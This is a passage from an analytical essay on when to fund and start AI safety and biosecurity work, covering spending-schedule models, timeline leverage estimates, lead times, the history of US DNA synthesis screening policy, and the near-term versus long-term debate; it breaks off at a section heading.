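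A planner should therefore find out what other people are working on before using the argument, but figures on this are scarce. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests analysing how much of the safety community's effort goes towards different dates. That would probably be more useful here than another survey about when AI will arrive.

### Spending now or saving for later

A funder can also leave money invested and spend it when the danger is closer. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates how fast funders should spend if they want a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. A simplified version of the model has three parts.

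1. Money *M* earns a return *i* and shrinks with spending *x*, so it changes each year by *iM − x*.
2. Spending adds *x^η* a year to a stock of research, *R*. With *η* = 0.3, their best guess, doubling the spending makes research grow only 1.23 times as fast, so it is wasteful to spend everything at once.
3. If AGI arrives when the stock is *R*, the chance of success is *1 / (1 + e^(−l(R − R0)))*. This is an S-shaped curve, where *R0* is the stock that gives an even chance and *l* sets how steep the curve is. The funder averages this chance over all the dates when AGI might arrive and looks for the spending plan with the highest average.

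The full version adds influence over AI developers, which becomes more expensive as others compete for it. The best average share of capital for the funder to spend each year between 2022 and 2030 depends on the median date for AGI and on how hard AGI is to make safe.

| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
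| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The bottom row gives ranges because the article's figures vary slightly from one part to another. Funders were actually spending at most 3% a year, less than in any of the nine cases.

Earlier dates favour faster spending at every level of difficulty, which agrees with Cotton-Barratt's direct model. The effect is greatest when safety is hard. The chance of success then starts near the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a little more research achieves almost nothing. If funders have decades, they can let their money grow until they can afford enough research to reach the steep part, but they gain much less by waiting if they have only a few years.

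The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook, who estimated them, reports spending only about five minutes on some. It also handles work by outsiders poorly, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. The amount of outside work matters most in Cotton-Barratt's argument, because money saved for the later problem will achieve little if universities and governments are going to solve it anyway.

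When Cook allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs, the best simple plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and about 6% afterwards. These rates are lower than the 35% in the most extreme case, but still more than twice the actual rate. The plan is the better guide for a funder who doesn't know which row or column of the table is right.

Money saved for later can be lost before it is spent. Cook and Corlouer put the wealth available to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, at $32.3 billion. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up $17 billion of this, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt 18 days after they published. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates that the movement's committed money grew 37% a year between 2015 and 2021 with FTX's share included, and 24% a year without it.

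In Cook and Corlouer's alternative model, which is about spending people's skills, trust and energy rather than money, the greatest effort should come after the single most likely year for AGI. This counterintuitive result probably does not refute the model, though a reader commenting on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* wondered whether it does. Estimates of when AGI will arrive usually have a long tail of late dates, so most of the probability can lie after the most likely year, and a movement that is still growing quickly gains by waiting. But the result depends on that growth continuing.

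Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated what a funder gains by correcting a mistake about the date. A funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines does 40% better by changing plan after learning that they are short. The gain is 20% for a funder who was nearly certain of short timelines and learns that they are medium. The uncorrected plan therefore achieves about 71% of what was possible if AGI comes early (1 / 1.4) and about 83% if it comes later (1 / 1.2). Expecting AGI too late loses more than expecting it too early, which is a reason to lean towards early dates when the odds are even.

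### Early knowledge protects for longer

Cotton-Barratt assumes that work on one problem does nothing for the other, but Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that safety knowledge lasts and reduces every later danger. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research during 18 months of very fast progress. If the computing power for extra safety research comes from customers, the company should usually use more of it early, because knowledge gained at the start protects against more of the later dangers.

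If the cumulative hazard is *H*, the chance of catastrophe is *1 − e^(−H)*. Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so *H* is about 1.39. Suppose a discovery halves all the hazard that comes after it.

- If researchers make the discovery at the start, *H* falls to 0.69 and the chance of catastrophe to 50%.
- If they make it when half of the hazard has passed, *H* is 0.69 + 0.35 = 1.04, and the chance is about 65%.

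In the second case, even a discovery that removed all the remaining danger would only bring the chance down to 50%. Waiting until a quarter of the hazard has passed does less harm, because later researchers could match the early discovery by cutting the remaining hazard to a third of its level rather than half.

Later safety researchers may well make faster progress, because they will have better tools and more capable models to study. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, weighs this advantage against the danger of going without protection in the meantime and points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research produces. The case for early work is therefore strongest where danger is already building up and knowledge carries over to later systems, and weakest for research on details of today's models that their successors won't share.

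### Do short timelines offer more leverage?

In 2026 the argument turned to *AI timelines*, estimates of how long it will be until AI has transformative effects on the world. Some people argue that most safety workers should plan for short timelines, even if long ones are as likely. Ord disagrees. Wiblin reports that Ord wants governments to hedge against early AI while also building institutions, movements and treaties, which may take many years. On this view, safety work as a whole should cover the full range of timelines, and people shouldn't use uncertainty as a reason to pick the most convenient date.

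The risk of finishing too late lowers the expected value of slow projects. If a project takes five years and there is a 20% chance that transformative AI comes first, the project's expected value falls by 20%. A slow project that would do twice as much good as the best quick one if finished in time would still be worth 1.6 times as much. It would lose that advantage if quick work were also much more neglected.

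Delaney gives reasons for and against prioritising short timelines. Short timelines leave less time for others to help and are easier to predict. People who plan for them can also switch to longer plans if AI is slow to arrive, which is easier than switching the other way. The reasons against are that junior researchers will have more influence in ten years, some agreements take many steps in sequence, and a future government may be more willing to regulate.

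People's views on the overall danger also affect the choice, and can favour either scenario. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI comes early, and catastrophe follows 30% of the time if it does but only 5% of the time if it comes late. The chance of an early catastrophe is then 6% and the chance of a late one is 4%, so most of the danger comes from the less likely scenario. But if early AI were almost certain to be fatal whatever anyone did, it would be better to work on the late scenario, where the work could still help.

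Delaney thinks the reasons for short timelines are slightly stronger and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived. This is a reasonable average but a poor plan for everyone to follow, because a project that pays off exactly on that date comes too late 30% of the time, and nobody would be doing the slow work that is most useful if AI arrives late. Delaney recognises this and recommends that people specialise, with staff at AI developers mostly planning for very short timelines and school students for longer ones.

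The most detailed attempt to measure the difference is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill. They define leverage as the good a person can expect to do if a scenario happens, leaving aside how likely that scenario is. They compare three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

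Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good that future would be by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes power, that no other catastrophe strikes, that enough people with good values have influence, and that society reflects and bargains well. A score of 1 would mean that a nearly ideal future is certain.

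| Estimate by | 2027 scenario | 2035 scenario | 2045 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both give 2035 the highest score, 29% above 2027 for Taylor and 54% above it for MacAskill. 2027 scores lower mainly because very fast progress could let a few people take control, and 2045 mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence. Taylor's figures for 2045 seem to contain an error, since the four probabilities multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14, but the ranking of the three years is the same either way.

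On these estimates, somebody should plan for 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that scenario as in the 2035 one. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year. If total work on takeover risk grew at the same pace, it would be 2.1 to 6 times as large after eight years. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, one unit of work would then reduce the risk 2.1 to 6 times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, which is above the threshold. Forethought also finds it plausible that experienced people who can start at once should focus on shorter timelines.

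Funders are in a different position because they can invest. At 8.5% a year, the long-run return that Cook and Corlouer assume, money almost doubles in eight years. This reduces the advantage of 2027 to a factor of between 1.1 and 3.1, so the answer depends on how fast the field grows. Forethought favours dates near 2035 for funders, partly because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027. For work on making the future better if there is no takeover, such as preventing coups that use AI, it tentatively favours dates around 2045, since humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover in that scenario.

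These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Taylor and MacAskill say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the 2027 scenario first. Planners also have to multiply leverage by probability. A planner who considers the 2035 scenario five times as likely as the 2027 one would need more than five times as much leverage in 2027 to prioritise the earlier scenario. By December 2026, the 2027 scenario leaves about a year for work to take effect.

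People who can do useful work immediately on a neglected problem have a good reason to give earlier risks more than their share of effort. The reason is weaker for funders and for people whose best project is slow. The field needs both immediate and slower work, so planners need to work out which is now in shorter supply.

### Do the wiki's budgets follow from its dates?

The Longterm Wiki's model allocates nearly two thirds of its recommended spending to critical work up to 2027, about a quarter to work up to 2030 and an eighth to long-term preparation. If we assume logarithmic returns, we can work out what a planner would have to believe to choose this split.

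Let *w* be a tier's importance, its probability times the loss at stake, and let *r* be the total work on it before its deadline. One more dollar is worth *w/r*. If *w/r* were higher for one tier than for another, moving money to it would do more good, so the best allocation makes *w/r* equal across tiers. Each tier's total should then be proportional to its importance. If the three tiers are equally important, they should get equal totals, so the tier with the nearest deadline should get the most per year.

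The midpoints of the wiki's ranges come close to this. Counting from the end of 2025, $4 billion a year for two years is $8 billion, $1.5 billion a year for five years is $7.5 billion, and $0.75 billion a year for ten years is also $7.5 billion. So the split follows from the dates if the planner thinks the tiers are equally important, expects nobody else to contribute, and gives long-term work a deadline at the end of 2035. The last assumption is doubtful, because many of the model's long-term windows stay open well beyond 2035. Over 20 years the long-term tier would receive $15 billion, which would be right if it were about twice as important as each of the others. A planner who thinks the loss of human control matters far more than that would need to spend more on it.

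The model also splits researchers' effort into shares of 40%, 40% and 20%. However these shares are assigned to the three tiers, they don't match the split of the money. Two tiers that receive equal shares each year would receive equal totals only if their deadlines were equally far away, and no two tiers have the same deadline. The difference might be justified because experienced researchers are harder to find than money and take years to train, so their time may be better spent on slower problems. But that would be a judgement about where skills are scarce, which the dates alone don't support.

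The model's separate budget lines add up to $1.8–3.6 billion a year, but the three tiers add up to $4.5–8 billion. The midpoint of the top tier alone is $4 billion, which is more than even the upper total for the budget lines. Knowing when risks become active may help to divide a budget, but it can't determine which total is right. That depends on what the last dollar would achieve compared with other uses for the money.

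Another Longterm Wiki page puts total investment in the field at about $650 million a year. Funding all three tiers would multiply that by about seven to twelve. If returns are logarithmic, and leaving aside past work, the last dollar of that larger budget would do only a seventh to a twelfth as much good as an extra dollar does now. That dollar might still be worth spending, given the size of the possible losses, but a planner would have to show that separately.

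The Longterm Wiki also divides resources by type of risk. Depending on the timeline, it gives 40–70% to misalignment (AI with goals its makers did not intend), 15–35% to misuse and 10–25% to structural risks. This could be compatible with the division by timing if much of the work on misalignment counts as urgent. But the activation model puts superintelligent AI with unintended goals under long-term risks. A planner who files misalignment there would give it about 12% of resources when dividing by timing and at least 40% when dividing by type.

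## Lead times: when work on each risk has to start

When work on a risk has to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the risk becomes active. Suppose one risk will become active in 2035 and researchers need ten years to prepare for it, while another will become active in 2027 and engineers can fix it in one year. The latest useful start is the activation date minus the lead time, which is 2025 for the distant risk and 2026 for the near one, so work on the distant risk has to start first.

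### Counting back from an uncertain date

Planners don't know activation dates, so the best they can do is work out the chance of being ready. As before, *F(t)* is the chance that a risk is active by year *t*. If people start a measure in year *s* and its lead time is *d* years, it is ready in year *s + d*. It is in time if the risk is still not active by then, and the chance of that is

*1 − F(s + d)*

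The Longterm Wiki's activation model gives a 75% chance that the cyber risk is active by 2027, so a two-year defensive measure begun in 2025 has a 25% chance of being ready in time. If the work starts three years later, it ends in 2030, when the model gives a 90% chance that the risk is active. For misaligned superintelligence, the model gives a 35% chance by 2035. It has no figure for 2038, but linear interpolation between the nearest years on either side gives about 47%.

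| Measure | Ready in time if begun in 2025 | Ready in time if begun in 2028 | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year measure against cyberattack | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| Ten-year programme on misaligned superintelligence | 65% | about 53% | about 12 points |

The loss from the delay is almost as large for the risk that seems decades away as for the one that seems imminent. To compare the two losses properly, a planner has to multiply each by the harm the measure would prevent. If both measures work equally well, delaying the superintelligence programme is the worse mistake whenever superintelligence would do more than 1.25 times as much harm as the cyberattacks (15 / 12). People who fear that superintelligence could end human civilisation would put the ratio far higher.

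A planner can also choose how likely they want to be to finish before a risk becomes active, then work back to a start date. In the wiki's model, the cyber risk has a 40% chance of being active by 2025, so a planner who wanted a 60% chance of being in time had to finish by then, which meant starting a two-year measure in 2023. As of December 2026, that start date is long past, and whether the measure is still worth starting depends on how much it can help if it is late.

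### What the calculation assumes

The formula gives a late measure no value, which is reasonable for a catastrophe that happens once and can't be undone, but wrong for most continuing harms, as it was for the stair gate. If a late measure keeps a share *k* of its value, its expected value is *1 − (1 − k) × F(s + d)*, as a fraction of its value if it were certain to be on time. Suppose a late cyber defence keeps 80% of its value. The three-year delay then lowers its expected value from 85% to 82%, a loss of 3 points instead of 15. If a late superintelligence programme is worth nothing, its loss stays at about 12 points, four times the loss for the cyber defence.

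The percentages also include worlds in which the risk never becomes active, where the superintelligence programme counts as "in time" although nobody needs it. The 12 points don't have this problem, because they cover only worlds in which the risk becomes active between 2035 and 2038. Planners should therefore rely more on how much a delay lowers the chance of being in time than on the chance itself.

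Lead times are uncertain too, and projects overrun more often than they finish early. If the cyber measure is equally likely to take two years or five, its chance of being ready in time falls from 25% to 17.5%, the average of 25% for two years and 10% for five. Lead times may also depend on the speed of AI progress. Fast progress brings the danger forward, but AI can speed up research on countermeasures, especially software. It does much less to shorten the time a parliament takes to pass a law.

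### What to do early and what to leave until later

A long lead time is a reason to start early, but early work can target the wrong problem. In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord set out considerations on both sides in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*.

| Consideration | Reasoning | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best way to reduce it | Waiting |
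| Course setting | People waste less effort if they correct a wrong direction sooner | Starting early |
| Self-improvement | Skills, influence and good organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner | Starting early |
| Growth | Invested money earns returns, and recruits bring in more recruits | Starting early |
| Serial depth | Some work consists of stages that have to follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper | Starting early |

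Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. Research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, since it might address the wrong risk or duplicate work others would have done anyway. An hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples suggested that a couple of years' head start was usually enough.

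The lead-time calculation can also account for nearsightedness. Waiting from 2025 to 2028 reduces the superintelligence programme's chance of being in time from 65% to 53%. Ignoring the possibility that the risk never arrives, the delay is worthwhile only if three years of learning would make the work at least 23% more useful (65 / 53 ≈ 1.23). If there is a 20% chance that the risk never arrives, the work would have to become about 36% more useful, because the programme helps in only 45% of worlds if begun in 2025 and 33% if begun in 2028. For the cyber measure, the work would have to become two and a half times as useful.

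A tenfold gain from waiting would easily meet all these requirements, but that figure now seems much too large, even though some details of future systems are still unclear. Ord was looking 25 to 35 years ahead, based on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. By 2026, Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, and researchers could study misbehaviour in existing systems rather than having to hypothesise about it.

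A shorter horizon also weakens the argument for growth. A movement that grows 20% a year is about 95 times as large after 25 years, close to the hundredfold return in the essay, but only 1.7 times as large after three. Similarly, a four-year degree is little use against a danger that arrives in three. Serial depth matters more as the deadline approaches, because a project with five consecutive one-year stages can't be finished in three years however many people join it. So in 2026, the advice to build first and research later holds mainly for people preparing for late AI.

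Ord did not completely separate building from research, since he allowed for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or gives the subject academic standing. A reader who replied to the Global Priorities Project's version of the essay went further, arguing that interesting research attracts researchers, while talk about doing research attracts people who like to talk about it. People also learn things by trying something that they can't learn by planning. This is a strong objection to postponing all direct work, though it supports small early projects better than a ten-year programme with a fixed design.

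### Acting before the problem is clear

Scholars of technology call a similar difficulty the *Collingridge dilemma*, after David Collingridge. A technology's effects are hard to predict before it is developed, but by the time they are apparent it is often too late to change them. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* suggests looking for a "sweet spot" in AI's possible effects over the next 5 to 15 years. These are close enough to current trends for people to prepare, but may be far enough away that nothing is entrenched yet.

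The suggestion is sensible for slow changes, such as new uses of AI in public services, but less reliable where progress is fast. If a forecast is as wrong as Todd's about FrontierMath, a danger that seems five years away could arrive in about a year. People may then not understand the problem until it is too late to deal with it.

The dilemma is less severe if people can easily correct an early measure. A voluntary standard is much easier to revise than a criminal law or a treaty, but measures that are easy to change are often easy to ignore. DNA synthesis screening, a countermeasure against biological weapons, has had both problems.

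### Twenty-five years of DNA synthesis screening

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies. Screening an order means checking whether the sequence is linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. AI might help someone design a weapon, but the design is harmless until that person obtains physical material. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) therefore treats synthesis as the key point at which to stop misuse.

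The danger was already visible in 2002, when scientists at Stony Brook in New York reported that they had made poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. One of them called it a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons without a natural sample. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron, one of the first companies to screen its orders, had agreed to test screening software, and in 2004 the geneticist George Church proposed that companies should screen every order (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

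That December, Congress made it a crime to make the smallpox virus without permission, punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law applied to any virus with at least 85% of the smallpox gene sequence. This arguably included vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies worried that an ordinary order could involve them in a serious crime. Two years later, a federal advisory board recommended repeal. Congress had acted before smallpox could easily be built from synthetic DNA, but it had written into law a definition that scientists thought was wrong.

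The same board recommended mandatory screening standards and a rule that federally funded researchers buy only from companies that met them. In 2007 a government working group chose voluntary guidelines instead, because officials could update them as the science changed and would not need to set up a regulator. The guidelines, published in 2010, avoided the smallpox law's rigidity, but companies could ignore them. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones were still inconsistent.

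The government announced its first funding requirement in April 2024. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the requirement was to apply from April 2025 to sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), and from October 2026 to sequences of at least 50. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

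The new US policy on synthetic DNA takes 340 days to phase in, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, an account of coverage in the journal *Science*. It will therefore be in full force in October 2027, nearly 21 years after the advisory board recommended a rule of this kind. The phase-in accounts for less than a year of that time, and reaching a decision and keeping to it took almost all the rest. A planner who counted only the 340 days would have started far too late. Such measures don't always take two decades, though, because the political part can shorten quickly when circumstances change.

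The 15-month delay mattered if the wiki's dates are right. If officials had met their deadline and used the same phase-in, the policy would have been in full force in July 2026. A straight line between the wiki's figures for biological weapons uplift (25% by 2025 and 50% by 2027) gives a 68% chance that the risk would not yet have been active by then, compared with about 53% by October 2027, the date with the delay. To make up for the delay, the stronger policy would have to be about 30% more effective than a version issued on time. Perhaps it is, but nothing suggests that officials needed 15 extra months to strengthen it.

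### What the law requires now

Under the November policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The details are in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

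- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has verified.
- They must also check who their customers are, tell the authorities about suspicious orders and store their records for eight years or more.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
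- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One person's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that federally funded organisations make up about three quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA, but a criminal would probably not have federal funding. The policy protects against criminals mainly if suppliers decide to screen all their customers, which NTI thinks some may do voluntarily.

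The policy has other gaps. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is concerned that the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves short fragments unscreened, 王 reports. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy doesn't apply to the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify DNA without having it made from scratch. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time and may not get enough money. Both scientists still consider screening worthwhile, and Esvelt expects the policy to make misuse harder.

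Only Congress can extend the requirement to the whole American market. Senator Tom Cotton's office announced the Senate version of the bill in February (*Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026), and House members introduced theirs on 31 August. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as still in committee. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills, pass the result early in its next term, and give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. Even on that schedule, the rules would probably not cover private customers until 2028, after the wiki's window for screening has closed.

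### How alarming events reopen a window

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy can change suddenly when a *policy window* opens, which happens when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. Mehta and Hopkins apply this idea to screening, counting three federal actions in the 12 years from 2006 to 2018 and 18 in the roughly four years from 2022. Their count includes letters, strategy papers and bills, so it measures political attention better than protection.

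The pandemic made biological danger more prominent, AI made it seem more urgent, and leading DNA companies supported binding rules, but no single event seems to have been enough. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials also signed an open letter of support in June.

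An earlier alarm had led to much less. In June 2006, a *Guardian* reporter ordered a harmless 78-letter fragment of the 185,000-letter smallpox genome under an invented company name and had it sent to a house in London. There were calls for stricter rules, and that summer seven companies formed a consortium to harmonise their safety practices. But according to Epstein and colleagues, the consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Experts disagreed about how to define a dangerous sequence, so in Kingdon's terms the problem was recognised but had no finished solution.

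Preparing a measure is therefore useful even when it has no immediate chance of adoption. Suppose a scare makes legislators willing to act, but only for six months. A group that needs two years to agree on a standard will miss the opportunity, while one with a tested standard and a draft law may succeed. The group can prepare without knowing when the scare will come, but it has to predict roughly what kind of measure people will want afterwards, and that prediction is again subject to the problem of nearsightedness.

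However, planners can't count on a warning. AI could go from apparently safe to catastrophic without a smaller disaster first, and a frightening event could lead to a hurried law as badly drafted as the smallpox law. Even a well-informed government might decide that a technology's benefits justify its danger, or refuse to restrict its own companies unless rival governments restrict theirs.

### Ranking measures by when the chance to act closes

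A companion page on the Longterm Wiki, the *Intervention Timing Windows* model, ranks countermeasures by how soon the chance to act on them will close. Sorting by activation date misses this, because a chance can disappear long before the risk arrives. For example, if engineers will settle the design of a new computer chip in 2027, anyone who wants it to include a safety feature needed in 2035 has to persuade them before the 2027 decision. The latest useful start is then the closing date minus the lead time, and the risk's activation date may not affect it.

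But a closing window makes a measure urgent without making it valuable, so the ranking works only among measures that a planner already considers worth having. The ranking also overstates the loss from missing a window that may reopen. If there is an even chance that an equally good opportunity will come in time, missing this one loses half of the measure's expected value instead of all of it.

The model treats international coordination as one of several closing windows. Coordination on synthetic DNA screening was still advancing in 2026, though this is only a partial test of the claim. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening mandatory for everyone who sells synthetic DNA in the European Union, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue. Ministers first debated it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech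 directive*, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. Britain has published voluntary guidance, but New Zealand's bill has stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms.

China has no national screening policy, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between China and the United States makes it harder to share information about suspicious customers. Yet major Chinese suppliers, including BGI, have joined an industry consortium and say they screen their orders. American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world market, so foreign companies have a commercial reason to meet American standards. Mehta and Hopkins think domestic rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders without a treaty.

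This is encouraging for screening, but it doesn't apply to every kind of agreement. A DNA company can serve both countries' markets by following the stricter rules. But two governments that limit their most powerful AI systems would each have to trust that the other was doing the same, and market access can't provide that trust. A planner should give separate closing dates to trade standards, information sharing and limits on AI development, even though all three count as international coordination.

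The activation model's window for biological screening, 2020 to 2027, is a more precise claim. The opening date is hard to defend, since companies were already screening orders in the early 2000s. The closing date is doubtful too. AI tools may make screening against lists of known dangers less useful by helping people design sequences the lists don't include, but suppliers can update their methods, and people will still need physical DNA after 2027. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written by Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

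An attacker can choose among suppliers, so screening by 80% of them would not stop 80% of attempts. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers unsure which companies might let a dangerous order through. Each supplier that starts screening, even in 2028 or later, makes an attacker's search harder, so the value of this work falls gradually rather than disappearing at the end of 2027.

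## What the labels near-term and long-term run together

The wiki's model sorts risks by date, but people who call a risk "near-term" or "long-term" often mean more than a date. They may also mean that the AI already exists, that the harm is certain, or that the harm would be very large. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, who described this problem in 2020, accept that researchers need some way to divide up their field, but argue that these labels cause confusion and fuel conflict between groups who could learn from each other.

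### Four questions behind two labels

Part of their evidence is how researchers had defined the terms. In a 2017 career guide, for example, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. He defined the first by timing and the second by AI's capability, so a problem that first appears in 2050 but is caused by AI no more advanced than today's fits neither definition.

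Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions:

- Capabilities: does the concern come from current AI or from much more advanced systems?
- Impacts: are the effects immediate, or do they reach far into the future?
- Certainty: do people understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
- Extremity: does the concern cover harms of every size, or only very large ones?

All four dimensions are matters of degree. Capabilities and impacts both concern time, whereas certainty and extremity are more often people's reasons for choosing a subject. The table shows roughly where four risks fall on these dimensions.

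| Risk | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with cloned voices | Current AI | Immediate | High, since it has victims | Severe for each victim, limited for society |
| Biased risk scores for criminal defendants | Current AI | Immediate, but may last for decades | High for the bias, low for its lasting effects | Moderate each year, possibly large in total |
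| A biological attack planned with AI's help | Current or slightly better AI | Sudden, perhaps within a few years | Low | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Superintelligent AI that escapes human control | Far beyond current AI | Permanent | Low | Possibly human extinction |

The biased scores come from a real controversy, which Baum (2018) recounts in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. The researcher Kate Crawford complained that biased software in the United States led to harsher prison sentences for African-Americans. A long sentence can deprive a family of income and a child of schooling, so the damage could continue long after a court replaces the software. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* warns that such bias, together with unemployment and the growing power of technology companies, could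 lock in far more extreme inequality around the world.

An activation date doesn't capture how long a harm lasts. Suppose two harms are already active and each costs $1 million in its first year. If the annual cost of one halves every year, its total cost is $1 million × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...), or $2 million. If the annual cost of the other falls by only 2% a year, its total is $1 million divided by 0.02, or $50 million. A planner who sorts by date would put both in the same group, although one is 25 times as costly as the other.

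The wiki's model also puts biological weapons and superintelligence in different groups, even though both are uncertain and extreme. Regardless of when the risks become active, a funder who insists on well-documented problems would turn down both, while one who looks for the largest possible losses would consider both.

The label "long-term" is vague. Most planners consider a century a very long time, but somebody who uses the label to mean thousands or millions of years might fairly reply that even a century of entrenched inequality is short.

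Prunkl and Whittlestone also place research groups on a chart of capabilities against impacts. They put New York's AI Now Institute under the immediate effects of current AI, and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI under the distant effects of both current and advanced AI. Their own work is on the medium- and long-term effects of current or slightly better AI, which they say researchers have neglected, though people often think their own subject deserves more attention. The labels probably did contribute to the neglect, since the subject is near-term by capability and long-term by impact.

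### Etzioni and Bostrom

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article arguing that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had warned of such a threat. His evidence was a survey of 193 fellows of the main American AI association, with a single question about when "we" would achieve superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied.

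| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni surveyed experts on when superintelligence would arrive. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that most of the experts saw no threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was close. Bostrom thought that expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, though he was very worried about the risk. Etzioni had not asked respondents whether superintelligence would be dangerous. When Bostrom asked researchers about the effect of human-level AI, more than half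 gave at least a 15% chance that it would be bad or extremely bad.

So the two sides could agree on the date and still disagree about what to do. Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that the real disagreement was about how much the risk matters (importance) and whether work on it today can achieve anything (tractability).

Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive late may still want safety work to start early, because that work could take a long time. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two researchers called for more research immediately, even though they expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They thought that making it safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination.

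*New article from Oren Etzioni* reports that Etzioni later proposed a list of warning signs that human-level AI was coming soon, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. Waiting for such signs is sensible only if they leave enough time to make AI safe. The summary of Etzioni's list adds that engineers will have to solve limited versions of AI safety before they can deploy self-driving cars and AI doctors. Those solutions may not work for much more capable systems.

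But timing still had some relevance. A quarter of the respondents to Etzioni's survey thought superintelligence would never come, so they saw nothing to prepare for. Prunkl and Whittlestone themselves say that much of the wider argument about advanced AI depends on whether large advances are possible soon.

### The case for each camp

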